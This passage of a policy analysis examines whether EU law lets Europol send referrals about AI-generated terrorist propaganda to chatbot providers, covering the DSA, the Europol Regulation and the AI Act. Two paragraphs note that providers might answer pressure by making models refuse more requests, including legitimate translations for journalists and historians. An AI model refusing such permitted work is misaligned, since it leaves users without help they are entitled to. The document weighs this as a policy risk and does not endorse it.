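Customised chatbots are harder to classify. A user writes instructions, such as always answering in the style of a particular preacher, and publishes the resulting chatbot in a catalogue. An authority could order the removal of a public description that called for an attack. But the chatbot generates a new answer for each visitor, and those answers have no public web address. If the instructions are hidden and the description is harmless, the authority may have nothing to identify in an order, even if the chatbot continually produces propaganda.

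A company could try to avoid removal orders by arguing that everything its model writes is the company's own content. If this argument succeeded, the company would escape the duties of a host but could become liable for the speech as its publisher, because the DSA's safe harbour covers only information provided by users.

### Can Europol send a referral to a model provider?

Referrals do not depend on these definitions, because the Europol Regulation lets Europol send them to the "online service providers concerned". That phrase is wider than "hosting provider", and a company that runs a chatbot is certainly an online service provider.

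It is unclear whether OpenAI is the provider concerned. If the speech is on a shared page that OpenAI stores, a referral to OpenAI looks no different from one to Telegram. If the user has copied the speech to Telegram, OpenAI cannot remove it there. Europol could argue that OpenAI is still concerned, because generating the speech may have broken its terms. This reading is possible, but it changes the purpose of a referral from checking an item to finding the person behind it.

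A referral about an unpublished conversation would be much harder to justify. Europol would not normally know about the conversation. Its experts also have to name an offence in every referral, and an unpublished text would often not yet involve one, because incitement to terrorism under the 2017 directive requires a message to the public.

A useful flag would name the accounts that posted the material, but the Europol Regulation also limits the personal data that the agency may pass to private companies. Europol can share publicly available personal data when this is strictly necessary for a referral in a specific case. That should allow it to send a public account name with a set of texts, but not a standing list of suspects for companies to watch.

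National police forces work under their own laws and may have more freedom. To find out who generated a text, they need to make a legal request for user data, which is a different procedure from a referral. OpenAI publishes separate reports on such requests.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates model providers directly, so it applies whether or not they host anything. Three of its rules are relevant to propaganda.

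The first, Article 5, has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that posed as a lonely teenager's friend and steered him towards an attack could fall under the ban. The ban probably wouldn't cover a generated speech that openly calls for violence, because its aim is not hidden, and most terrorist propaganda is similarly open.

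Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text, pictures, audio and video in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. The rule also applies to open-source generators. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments that year gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to comply. The marks could help platforms count generated propaganda, though propagandists can remove many of them.

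The Act also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Since August 2025 their providers have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the models against misuse and report serious incidents. The Commission began enforcing these duties in August 2026 by questioning companies about their security procedures, according to The Next Web. Open-weight models that meet the threshold are not exempt, so their developers have to consider misuse before release, because nobody can recall the files afterwards.

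A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. It lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A Russian campaign to influence an election fits this description well, but a supporter of a terrorist group who generates ten recruitment messages a week probably doesn't, even if one of the messages persuades somebody to carry out an attack.

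None of the three rules lets an authority notify a provider about a particular user or text. Like the DSA's risk assessments, they concern how companies design and test their systems. The Next Web reports that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the guidance on the AI Act focuses more on existential risks than on risks to fundamental rights. A provider could therefore comply by making its model refuse more requests, and would face little pressure to check how many of those requests were legitimate.

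### The case for official referrals

The main argument for extending referrals to model providers is that providers can stop the production of propaganda. Anthropic did so when it banned the French agency's account, and a referral could lead to such a decision sooner. The police and Europol see what appears across many platforms, but only the provider can see whether it was all generated from a single account.

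Some dangerous material never becomes public. The European Commission warns that people misuse generative AI to write instruction manuals for attacks. If someone generates a bomb-making guide and follows it alone, no platform receives it and the TCO Regulation doesn't apply. A referral won't help either if nobody else knows about the guide. But if police find an earlier guide on a suspect's computer, they could send it to model providers, which could look for other users who obtained similar instructions.

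An official procedure could also be more open. Companies, researchers and authorities already exchange information about accounts under arrangements that outsiders cannot examine. The EU could require Europol to record each referral, give its legal reasons and publish totals. The Commission's plan for identifying AI-generated propaganda does not mention model providers, but they may still cooperate without such rules.

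### The case against

Opponents can reply that a chat is closer to a notebook than to a public post. People use chatbots to draft novels, examine their own beliefs and ask questions they would not ask another person. If they think a police notice could lead an employee to read those conversations, some will avoid the subject of terrorism, including people who want help leaving an extremist group.

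Mistakes could also lead companies to look through the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the flagged material. Suppose Europol sent 10,000 texts a year to each of five providers, and each provider searched its records by meaning for every text. At the 1 per cent error rate that Krishna and colleagues used in their tests, those 50,000 searches could produce about 500 false matches a year.

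The police could also influence what a model writes for everyone. A platform that accepts a mistaken referral deletes one post, whereas a model provider might adjust a filter, and the model could then refuse to translate similar speeches for journalists and historians. Those users would not know that a police notice had contributed to the refusal, so the mistake would be harder to detect and challenge than the wrongful removal of a public post.

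FRA has warned that referrals to platforms make it unclear whether the authority or the company is accountable for a removal. This would be worse for private chats, because outsiders could not compare the decision with the original text. Users of a model provider might also lack the DSA's right to complain about a ban, since the rules on internal complaints apply to online platforms. OpenAI lets users challenge some moderation decisions, but other providers may not.

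The case for referrals is strongest for material that is already public and clearly illegal. Europol could send such texts to providers, which would search only for exact or nearly exact wording, and a person could check any match before the company banned the account. The provider could tell the user about the referral, unless this would endanger an investigation, and an independent body could review a sample of cases. The provider would not give Europol the user's name without a separate legal request. These safeguards would slow the process somewhat, and the search would miss propaganda that users had thoroughly rewritten, but one referral could still stop an account that was producing hundreds of texts.

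The case for referring lawful but extreme material is much weaker. On a platform, the company's terms at least apply to something the user chose to publish. In a private chat, the police would be asking a company to act on lawful words that may never be read by anyone else.
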